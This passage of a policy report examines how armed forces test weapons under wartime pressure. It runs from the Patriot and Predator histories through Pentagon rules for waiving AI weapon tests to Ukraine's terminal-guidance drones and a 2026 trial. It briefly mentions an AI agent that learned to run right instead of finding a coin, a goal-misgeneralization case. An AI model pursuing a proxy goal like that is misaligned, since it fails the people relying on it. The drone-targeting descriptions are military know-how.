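| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. The Patriot would miss at either speed, because it lost a target once the gate had moved by half its width. That took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100.

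Tracking depends on the interval between two time readings, so the same error in every reading would have nearly cancelled out and done little harm. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others. This partial repair helped to cause the failure, because the Patriot was comparing a more accurate time with a less accurate one.

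The Army had a warning two weeks earlier. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the devices might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, simple arithmetic gives 50% after 20 hours:

20% × (20 ÷ 8) = 50%

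Army officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed nobody ran a Patriot for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Holding the Patriot back for a full programme of tests would have been hard to justify while Scuds were falling. But running a battery for a day against simulated Scuds would probably have exposed this fault, and so would a commander's order to report the longest continuous run. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict, which shows it could adapt quickly once it understood a problem. It kept the Patriot, and later versions became one of the main Western defences against ballistic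 missiles.

### The Predator drone

The United States sent the Predator, an unarmed surveillance drone, to Bosnia in 1995 while it was still a technology demonstration. Its initial operational test came in October 2000. By the time the Pentagon's test office published the results, the Air Force had bought all 12 systems it planned to own, each with four aircraft.

The Predator did badly in the test, according to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002). It was supposed to watch an area 400 nautical miles away 75% of the time, but the test data suggested it could manage 60%. Its errors in locating targets were about twice the allowed limit. Poor weather grounded it three times, and a safety problem kept its de-icing wings out of the trial. DOT&E concluded that the system was "not operationally effective or suitable". Air Force testers agreed about the faults but rated it effective and suitable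 with limitations.

The verdict on the Predator drone came out as the drone was becoming famous. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power think tank, armed Predators were in Uzbekistan within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were operating when the war in Afghanistan began on 7 October. It credits this speed to Big Safari, an Air Force office that specialised in rapid acquisition. The Air Force described its trials of the drone's Hellfire missiles as experimental and did not give the results to the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

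DOT&E attributed the gap between its findings and the drone's success in the field to commanders who knew the Predator's limits and gave it missions it could handle, and to operators who had found workarounds, some of them cumbersome. DOT&E measured the drone against everything the military had asked for, but a commander without a better way to watch a road for 20 hours could reasonably use it anyway. Some of the faults still had consequences. About 20 Predators had been lost by the time Air & Space Forces Magazine published *The Little Predator That Could*, and an Air Force official told the magazine that most had gone down over enemy territory. These losses were easier to accept than losses of manned aircraft because the drones carried no crew.

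The Air Force soon began flying Predators with the de-icing wings and later bought a larger successor, the Reaper. It retired the Predator in 2018. Wide adoption is good evidence that commanders found the drone useful, but weaker evidence about harm to people on the ground. In February 2010, a Predator crew in Afghanistan wrongly reported that a civilian convoy was hostile, and American helicopters killed as many as 23 people. A US military investigation blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting, among other failures. Nobody could have predicted from the 2000 test how often crews would make such mistakes, because it examined the Predator as a surveillance aircraft.

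### A safety calculation in the Manhattan Project

The American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb was urgent, but its scientists still checked whether the bomb could destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could then heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. The physicist Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and others studied the question again before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945.

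Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which is dated August 1946, after the bombs had been used. A fire of this kind can spread only if

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three physicists chose a pessimistic value, close to assuming that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction. Even with that value, the heated air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature, so it would cool and the reaction would stop. They still thought the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

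The check needed only a few physicists and did not delay the bomb. It also concerned a disaster that would have killed the decision-makers and everyone they knew. The project took less care over a smaller danger to other people. Officials did not evacuate or warn families near the Trinity site, and radioactive fallout reached their land. The United States also dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test of that design, because the physicists were confident it would work and had very little enriched uranium.

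A later miscalculation shows why LA-602's pessimistic assumption was valuable. LA-602 had used a worst-case value for a reaction that nobody had measured, whereas the American designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, relied on a best guess. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, and the fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

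### Why selected cases mislead

The Mark 14 torpedo shows that combat doesn't always reveal a fault quickly, and the Predator drone shows that a system can fail its operational test and still be useful. Case histories like these can disprove sweeping claims, but they don't show how often rushing a system into use goes wrong.

Suppose armed forces field 100 systems early and another 100 after full testing. Serious faults appear in 20 of the early systems and 10 of the tested ones. A historian who studies only failures finds 30 cases, two-thirds of them rushed, and may conclude that rushing usually leads to disaster, although 80% of the rushed systems worked. A historian who studies only successes finds 80 rushed systems and 90 tested ones, a small difference that obscures the fact that rushing doubled the rate of serious faults. To judge whether the rush was worthwhile, both would also need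 to know how much harm a delay would have caused, which official investigations seldom estimate.

The proximity fuze used radio to explode a shell near an aircraft. The same Bureau of Ordnance required it to reach a 50% success rate before it could go into production, according to the Naval Submarine League. The magnetic exploder also scored 50% in 1926, but the fuze became one of the celebrated successes of the war, so a low pass mark can't by itself explain why the exploder failed. The long gap in destructive tests after 1926 is a more likely reason.

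The people who report success can also exaggerate it. After the Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriots had succeeded against most of the Scuds they engaged. In a separate review later in 1992, GAO found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed Scud. Others may also have succeeded, but the Army had collected too little data to know.

The faults in the torpedo, the rifle and the Patriot all endangered American servicemen, which made official inquiries more likely. A collection of reports from such inquiries probably includes too few cases in which foreign civilians were the main victims.

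Well-known failures can influence policy long afterwards. At the 2001 confirmation hearing of the Pentagon's new test director, Senator John Warner warned against another problem like the M16's. The director's first annual report repeated a finding by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, that the Pentagon was fielding many smaller systems without adequate testing. Hardly any of those systems are remembered as disasters or triumphs, but a fair estimate of the risk of inadequate testing would have to include them.

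## Which tests can armed forces now skip, and who decides?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons lets a senior official waive a review by top leaders, but not the tests themselves. In January 2026 the Pentagon also ordered the creation of a board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. Most of the department's testing rules for AI are its own policies, so officials are now allowed to skip much of the testing, though it is much harder to find out whether they have done so.

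### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last revised it publicly in January 2023. Contrary to some news reports, it does not ban autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by a person. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects the target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks but not every tank of a given model.

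Some autonomous weapons need senior review, which means extra approval from three top officials. Four questions settle whether a new system needs it:

1. Is it a weapon system? The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed drones, mines, or software that is not a weapon system.
2. Does a person select the targets? If so, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This group includes drones with terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen.
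3. Does it do only certain defensive or non-lethal jobs? The directive exempts supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It also exempts weapons that only disrupt equipment, for example by jamming.
4. Have the officials already approved it? An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or mission change substantially.

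Any other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

Before fielding a weapon, the officials must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also confirm that operators are trained to understand its limits, that someone will monitor it in use, and that lawyers have finished their review.

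Under these definitions, much of the AI used in current wars does not need senior review. A drone that locks on to a truck its operator chose counts as semi-autonomous, even though its software could lose that truck behind smoke and lock on to another. The directive also doesn't cover decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people who formally decide, unless they are part of a weapon. An officer who approves a wrong proposal can cause as much harm as an autonomous drone that selects the wrong target.

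Senior review is required in addition to testing. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the directive covers must go through verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational tests. This applies whichever purchasing route the armed forces use, and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check that the weapon can survive cyberattacks, and confirm that its makers can quickly reprogram it on new data. When developers later change the system, further tests must show that they have not weakened critical safety features.

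The directive sets no pass mark for tests. They should give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and its makers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some flexibility makes sense, since a missile-defence gun at sea and a drone hunting vehicles near a town need different limits. But this flexibility also allows an official to accept a higher error rate in wartime without waiving any rule.

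### The waiver for "urgent military need"

Any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review for "urgent military need". The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate duty to test, so a weapon with a waiver should still go through realistic trials. However, the reviewers no longer have to confirm that those trials took place, and their review was one of the few points where people outside the programme would notice a missing test.

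The directive does not define "urgent military need," limit how long a waiver may last, or require officials to complete the review later.

Congress has since required the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, under the law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the current one.

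Lawmakers can question a waiver, but the law gives them no veto, and the weapon may have been in use for a month before they hear of it. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must also tell the committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

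The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### The January 2026 strategy memo

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the United States went to war with Iran. In a paragraph on a "wartime approach to blockers", he called for removing blockers to data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing rules among the blockers, although the words before it could, on their own, mean obstacles to testing. Hegseth also told officials to approach trade-offs in risk "as if we were at war".

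The memo orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which will meet monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". The board therefore cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for major programmes. But Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's manual on AI tests are department policy, and the memo makes no exception for them. Read literally, the memo lets the board waive tests that still apply under the deputy secretary's waiver.

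It is also unclear whether the board would have to report its waivers to Congress. The reporting law covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09, but the board's authority comes from the memo, which does not require it to publish its decisions.

The under secretary who sets up the board also approves autonomous weapons before development, may request a waiver of that approval, and oversees the standards for developmental tests. Since August 2025 the under secretary has also supervised the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who leads its work on responsible AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. An official responsible for both speed and safety can settle disputes quickly. But the memo requires monthly figures on how fast the main AI projects deploy and none on how often they fail.

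Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say whether he meant the alignment of AI models or agreement between offices. The second meaning would make the sentence an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

If he meant the behaviour of models, he gave one answer for every system without estimating the harm from delay or from faults. The memo's projects range from office tools to AI agents for "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A delay may be sensible for targeting even if the same delay would be foolish for office tools.

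Part of his complaint is fair. Military software needs a security permit called an authorization to operate, and the memo calls for offices to accept one another's permits sooner. Dropping a duplicate check reduces safety very little. The memo also calls for better simulations, which testers could use, and for criteria for "robust experimentation". Its terms for AI suppliers include a 30-day target for deploying new models and a right to "any lawful use". These terms put pressure on companies as well as military testers.

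### Cuts to the independent test office

Testing rules also depend on people who check that programmes follow them. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute. The order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By January 2026 it had 45.

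DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 35%, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows. In the four years to 2024, the figure had stayed between 237 and 266. The remaining staff still have more to do, because the office went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to almost four. Some teams lost far more posts than others:

| Civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
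|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

GAO's staffing table for May 2025 adds up to only 89 posts, including the front office, so it does not account for all 126. The order also abolished two directorates, including one for emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

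The 92 programmes came off the list for different reasons. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The armed services still have to test weapons that DOT&E does not oversee, but DOT&E does not separately analyse the results.

Fast-track purchases are a bigger worry. The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway lets the services field equipment without some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. They also said that they now covered weapons outside their expertise, which made it more likely that troops would receive equipment with undocumented faults. Defense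 News points out that GAO did not identify a case of this happening. But fewer people are now looking for such faults, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that there are none.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He wrote that an internal review had found functions at DOT&E that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. In a speech in November 2025, he explained the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon would accept a greater chance of buying something flawed so that troops would be less likely to fight without equipment they need.

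That can be a good trade when users discover flaws early and can fix them cheaply. When nobody discovers the flaw until combat, as with the Mark 14 torpedo, the extra acquisition risk becomes operational risk. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that a halt to a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

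President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance even outside the conditions its makers intended. The agent that learned to run right instead of finding the coin would fail this demanding standard.

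The memorandum could also improve the Pentagon's ability to test AI. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI, some of which may stay classified. A separate plan for new computing facilities should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The stated aims of testing are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. The list does not include telling civilians from combatants, although the memorandum says elsewhere that AI can help minimise harm to civilians.

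NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year. By contrast, the waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon has no maximum length.

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a new version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it.

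Before the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would rewrite the policy without thinking through the consequences, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But armed forces have less incentive to fix faults that endanger only foreign civilians.

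The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that picks its own targets can meet that standard if people decide carefully when and where to activate it. This is looser than the description a Pentagon official gave NOTUS, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A new version of the directive could therefore keep every reference to human judgment and still weaken the tests. A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the board could not change them.

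### Recording the "risk of inaction"

After a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, Hegseth issued a memo dated 5 November 2026 on requests to use counter-drone equipment. He told officials to start recording any delay or denial of these requests as a "risk of inaction" and reporting it to the task force that coordinates these defences. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes him as promising that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

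Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the memo waives tests, and military organisations must still send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers. But the memo means that an official who asks for another week of trials now creates a record of risk, while one who approves a poorly tested jammer does not, at least under the provisions Vincent describes.

Such records could still be useful, since a log of real delays and the drone flights that followed would be better evidence of the harm from waiting than a guess. For a fair comparison, officials would also have to log the jammers that disrupted civilian radio and the interceptors that hit the wrong aircraft.

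Many counter-drone weapons do not need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, but they still need realistic tests.

### Europe and other countries

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems that armed forces or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion is permanent and does not require an emergency. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. If someone later uses a military system for policing or civilian work, the Act can apply to it.

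A European defence ministry therefore needs no waiver from the AI Act. It may still have to follow national testing rules, and every EU country is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal review of new weapons.

By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, but it is not legally binding and provides no inspectors. China and Russia had not endorsed it. Both have published general positions on military AI, but neither is known to have published rules as detailed as the American ones on who may approve an autonomous weapon without the usual review. Britain published a directive in 2024 that covers military AI in general, not only weapons.

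American waivers attract more attention partly because the United States publishes the rules that officials are waiving. If another country announces no waivers, its forces could be testing everything, have no rule to waive, or be keeping their decisions secret.

### Evidence that officials skipped tests

GAO's October 2026 audit shows more about what happens in practice than these rules do. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO asked ten Pentagon organisations about one use each, and four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,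 report shows* that the surveyed projects included target-recognition software.

The Pentagon also lacked staff to promote the principles. The office responsible for them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

These findings show that the Pentagon applies its own guidance unevenly. GAO did not choose the ten cases at random, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the 378 uses have similar gaps. Teams may also test thoroughly without a requirement or ignore one they have on file, so the requirements alone do not show which systems were tested.

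To show that officials skipped a test, an investigator would need the rule that applied, the date of fielding, and either a signed waiver or a test record with a gap in it. The notices to Congress and the board's decisions would supply much of this and show what kind of requirement officials had waived. Dropping a duplicate security form is very different from cancelling a trial of a target detector against civilian trucks, even if the board's minutes list each as one barrier removed.

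## What was tested before autonomous drones were used in Ukraine?

Ukraine openly lets its armed forces use weapons that have not finished the state trials normal in peacetime. Many of its drones now use terminal guidance to reach a target that a pilot has chosen. Ukraine began buying such drones in 2024, and its defence ministry held the first large common test of the technology in September 2026. Makers and army units had already run their own trials but published little about what those trials measured.

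### How terminal guidance works

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link all the way to the target, but the link is often worst near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. The video may arrive two or three seconds late, during which a vehicle moving at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

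Terminal guidance removes the need for a link during this last stretch. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, an attack goes like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone cannot use its targeting functions.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the quality of the signal. If jamming becomes heavy, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through the jammed area.
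3. The pilot finds a target in the video, with the help of an enlarged view in a corner of the screen, and locks on to it.
4. The software flies the drone into the target. The pilot can still nudge its course if the link works. If the link fails, the drone carries on alone.

A similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, consists of a camera and a small computer and costs $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network redraws the target's outline as the target moves. Such systems can lock on to people as well as vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026).

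The pilot can lock on from beyond the reach of a local jammer, so jamming near the target no longer stops the attack. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeed 10% to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. CSIS puts the success rate with autonomous navigation at about 70% to 80%. Dividing one by the success rate gives the average number of drones needed per hit, which is seven to ten without autonomous navigation and one or two with it. This roughly matches the drop CSIS reports, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

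These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and CSIS does not say how many flights the figures cover. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that one manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", that drones had trouble following moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Both could be right about different cameras, but without a common test a buyer had no good way to tell.

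Pilots could also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. Russia began using these drones in mid-2024, and Ukraine was trying to catch up a year later. Delaying terminal guidance for more tests would therefore have been less harmful than it looks from a comparison with radio-controlled drones alone.

### Locking on to a target and choosing one

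Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", so some reports make the machines sound more independent than they are. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. Some long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, but planners choose their targets beforehand.

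Drones with terminal guidance are also only semi-autonomous by the American definition, but Ukrainian companies already sell some of the technology an autonomous weapon would need. One company, ZIR System, sells a kit that labels objects in the camera's view, including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and can lock on from 1 km away.

If a pilot must confirm each target, the labels are only advice, but a drone that may attack anything with a certain label is an autonomous weapon. The two versions could share nearly all their software, but they need different tests. For terminal guidance, testers mainly need to know whether the drone stays with the vehicle the pilot chose. For autonomous selection, they also need to know how often the drone chooses something it should not attack.

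### How widely Ukraine uses guidance

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had yet used AI drones on a large scale.

Ukraine was using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike Russian targets by August 2026, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026). More than 200 Ukrainian companies made AI-enabled drones, and the government wanted every front-line drone to have computer vision and AI, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*.

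The ministry also announced in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not publish the number of strikes at either date. The figure counts successful strikes rather than the success rate, so it could rise because units launched more guided drones, even if a smaller share of them hit.

### How Ukraine admits weapons to service

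Ukrainian law has two main routes for approving a new weapon. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Adoption into service, authorization for operational use, and codification of new weapons* explains them using a rifle as an example. On the normal route, called adoption into service, the state sets the requirements. If it wants a barrel that lasts for 10,000 shots, testers fire the rifle at different rates, in heat, cold and dirt. The developer fixes any faults, the rifle is tested again, and state trials come last. The process can take years.

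The faster route is authorization for operational use. During what the law calls a "special period", which includes the present war, it is open to weapons that have not completed all the required tests. The developer's own test results are enough if they confirm the performance the developer declared.

A weapon then needs codification, which gives it an entry in the supply catalogue and a NATO stock number so that the state can buy it. In 2023 and 2024, officials cut this step from several months to 20 days and then to 10. Codification is mostly paperwork, so speeding it up doesn't necessarily make a weapon less safe.

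The government has also loosened the tests for drones. Since October 2023 it has approved them for use after either joint tests by government departments or a study of the characteristics the manufacturer declares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation* (2023). The General Staff still set technical requirements for each type. On 2 March 2026 the government let manufacturers approve their own technical specifications, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). The state can now buy tactical drones without its standard quality checks if the manufacturer provides a certificate and takes full responsibility for quality, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

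This process provides mainly verification and much less validation, because the company that wrote the specification may have left out conditions that matter in combat. A guidance module could meet every declared figure for speed and range without anyone having measured how often it switches to the wrong vehicle. Full responsibility gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid duds, since army units will complain about them. It gives a weaker reason to avoid hitting civilians near the front, who are much less likely to find out who made the drone.

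The older process, which required years of state trials for each design, would have been too slow for the number of drones Ukraine needed, and Russian jammers would have made the drones useless before units received them. Officials approved 140 drone designs in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. According to the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, the country had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and more than 500 by 2026. Ukraine had good reason to drop the long trials, but that doesn't explain why it didn't run a short common test of guidance modules until 2026.

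### Brave1 and foreign companies

Brave1 is a state-backed organisation that funds military technology, connects manufacturers with army units and runs trials. Its online marketplace offers the armed forces 46 AI products, including target-recognition software and terminal guidance modules.

In one set of range trials, eight manufacturers flew new FPV drones up to 25 km and attacked targets under several kinds of jamming. Prus, in *Ukraine tests new long-range FPV drones*, reports that some completed the full test cycle, though the ministry did not say how many. Each category of drone has its own test method, and companies without a government contract can take part. The ministry spends 80% of its funding for unmanned systems on those with the best results in battle and 20% on newer technology. A manufacturer whose drones keep missing should therefore lose sales, but hitting the wrong truck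 will only hurt its results if somebody identifies the mistake.

Developers can also test their software on recorded footage. Avengers Labs, a ministry platform, has 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Its own software detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams (its recall) and takes 2.2 seconds to find each item, according to *Smart weapons*. The ministry does not give the software's precision, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its alerts are false.

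The platform's developers know how to look for false alerts. CSIS describes a validation set that shares no footage with the training data. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, this set includes tanks in other colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and inside anti-drone nets. The set resembles the hidden test data that the Pentagon's manual requires, but the ministry has not listed a good score on it among the conditions for approving a drone.

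Foreign companies can also test products on the front line. Under the "Test in Ukraine" program, announced by Brave1 in July 2025, they send a product, train Ukrainian users online and wait for the armed forces to report back, according to Reuters' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Digital State's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation* notes that the German company Diehl completed the first trial, which tested a ground vehicle. By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, some in battle, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*.

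Some earlier trials of foreign drones were careful. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces flew it over contested territory only after it passed, and it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back coordinates for a rocket strike. The X2 drone from Skydio, another American company, was designed around older US military requirements. It used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while they developed a replacement. Peacetime testing had been little help because it was against the wrong threat, and a range with Russian-style jammers would have exposed the problem without wartime use.

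### The September 2026 trial

The ministry and Brave1 compared seven companies' guidance systems under the same rules in a trial. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* dates the announcement of the trial to 8 September 2026. The drones were multirotors in a class above 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. Each had to fly 2 km, then detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself.

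Each of the seven teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* calls this the first large-scale test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. It also confirms that forces were already using guidance in combat, so the trial helped officials decide what to buy in quantity rather than whether to use the technology.

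Suppose that a drone hits with probability p on every attempt. It can pass with three hits, or with two hits and one miss, which can come in three different orders:

chance of passing = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The formula also holds if a team stops after its second hit. It gives these results:

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

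A drone that misses half the time therefore has an even chance of getting a recommendation, while one that hits 70% of the time has about a one in five chance of not getting one. At the 95% confidence level, two hits in three attempts are consistent with any true hit rate from 9% to 99%, and even three hits in three attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 29%. The ministry did not publish the individual scores, which would not have been enough to rank the six winners.

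The seven results together are more informative about the technology as a whole. If every drone had a true hit rate of 50%, six or more would pass only about 6% of the time. At 70%, that would happen 53% of the time. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the group hits far more often than the 10% to 15% that operators reported for ordinary FPV missions, at least on a test range without enemy fire. It also suggests progress since the developer complained in 2025 about recognising targets at 500 metres. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which may not be quite true if a team fixed a fault between flights or if bad weather affected everyone.

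A longer trial would separate good drones from mediocre ones much better. If each team had 20 attempts and needed 14 hits, a drone with a 50% hit rate would pass about 6% of the time and one with an 80% hit rate about 91%. Seven teams would use up to 140 drones, the number Ukraine built about every 40 minutes in 2024. Supplying the drones was therefore not a serious obstacle, though range time and target vehicles might be harder to spare.

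As far as the published scenario shows, the trial did not test whether the drones could tell military targets from civilian ones. The ministry describes one type of target and no civilian vehicles, and teams passed or failed based only on hits. The description also does not mention jamming, smoke, darkness or a second vehicle crossing the drone's path. Testers may have tried some of these without publishing the results.

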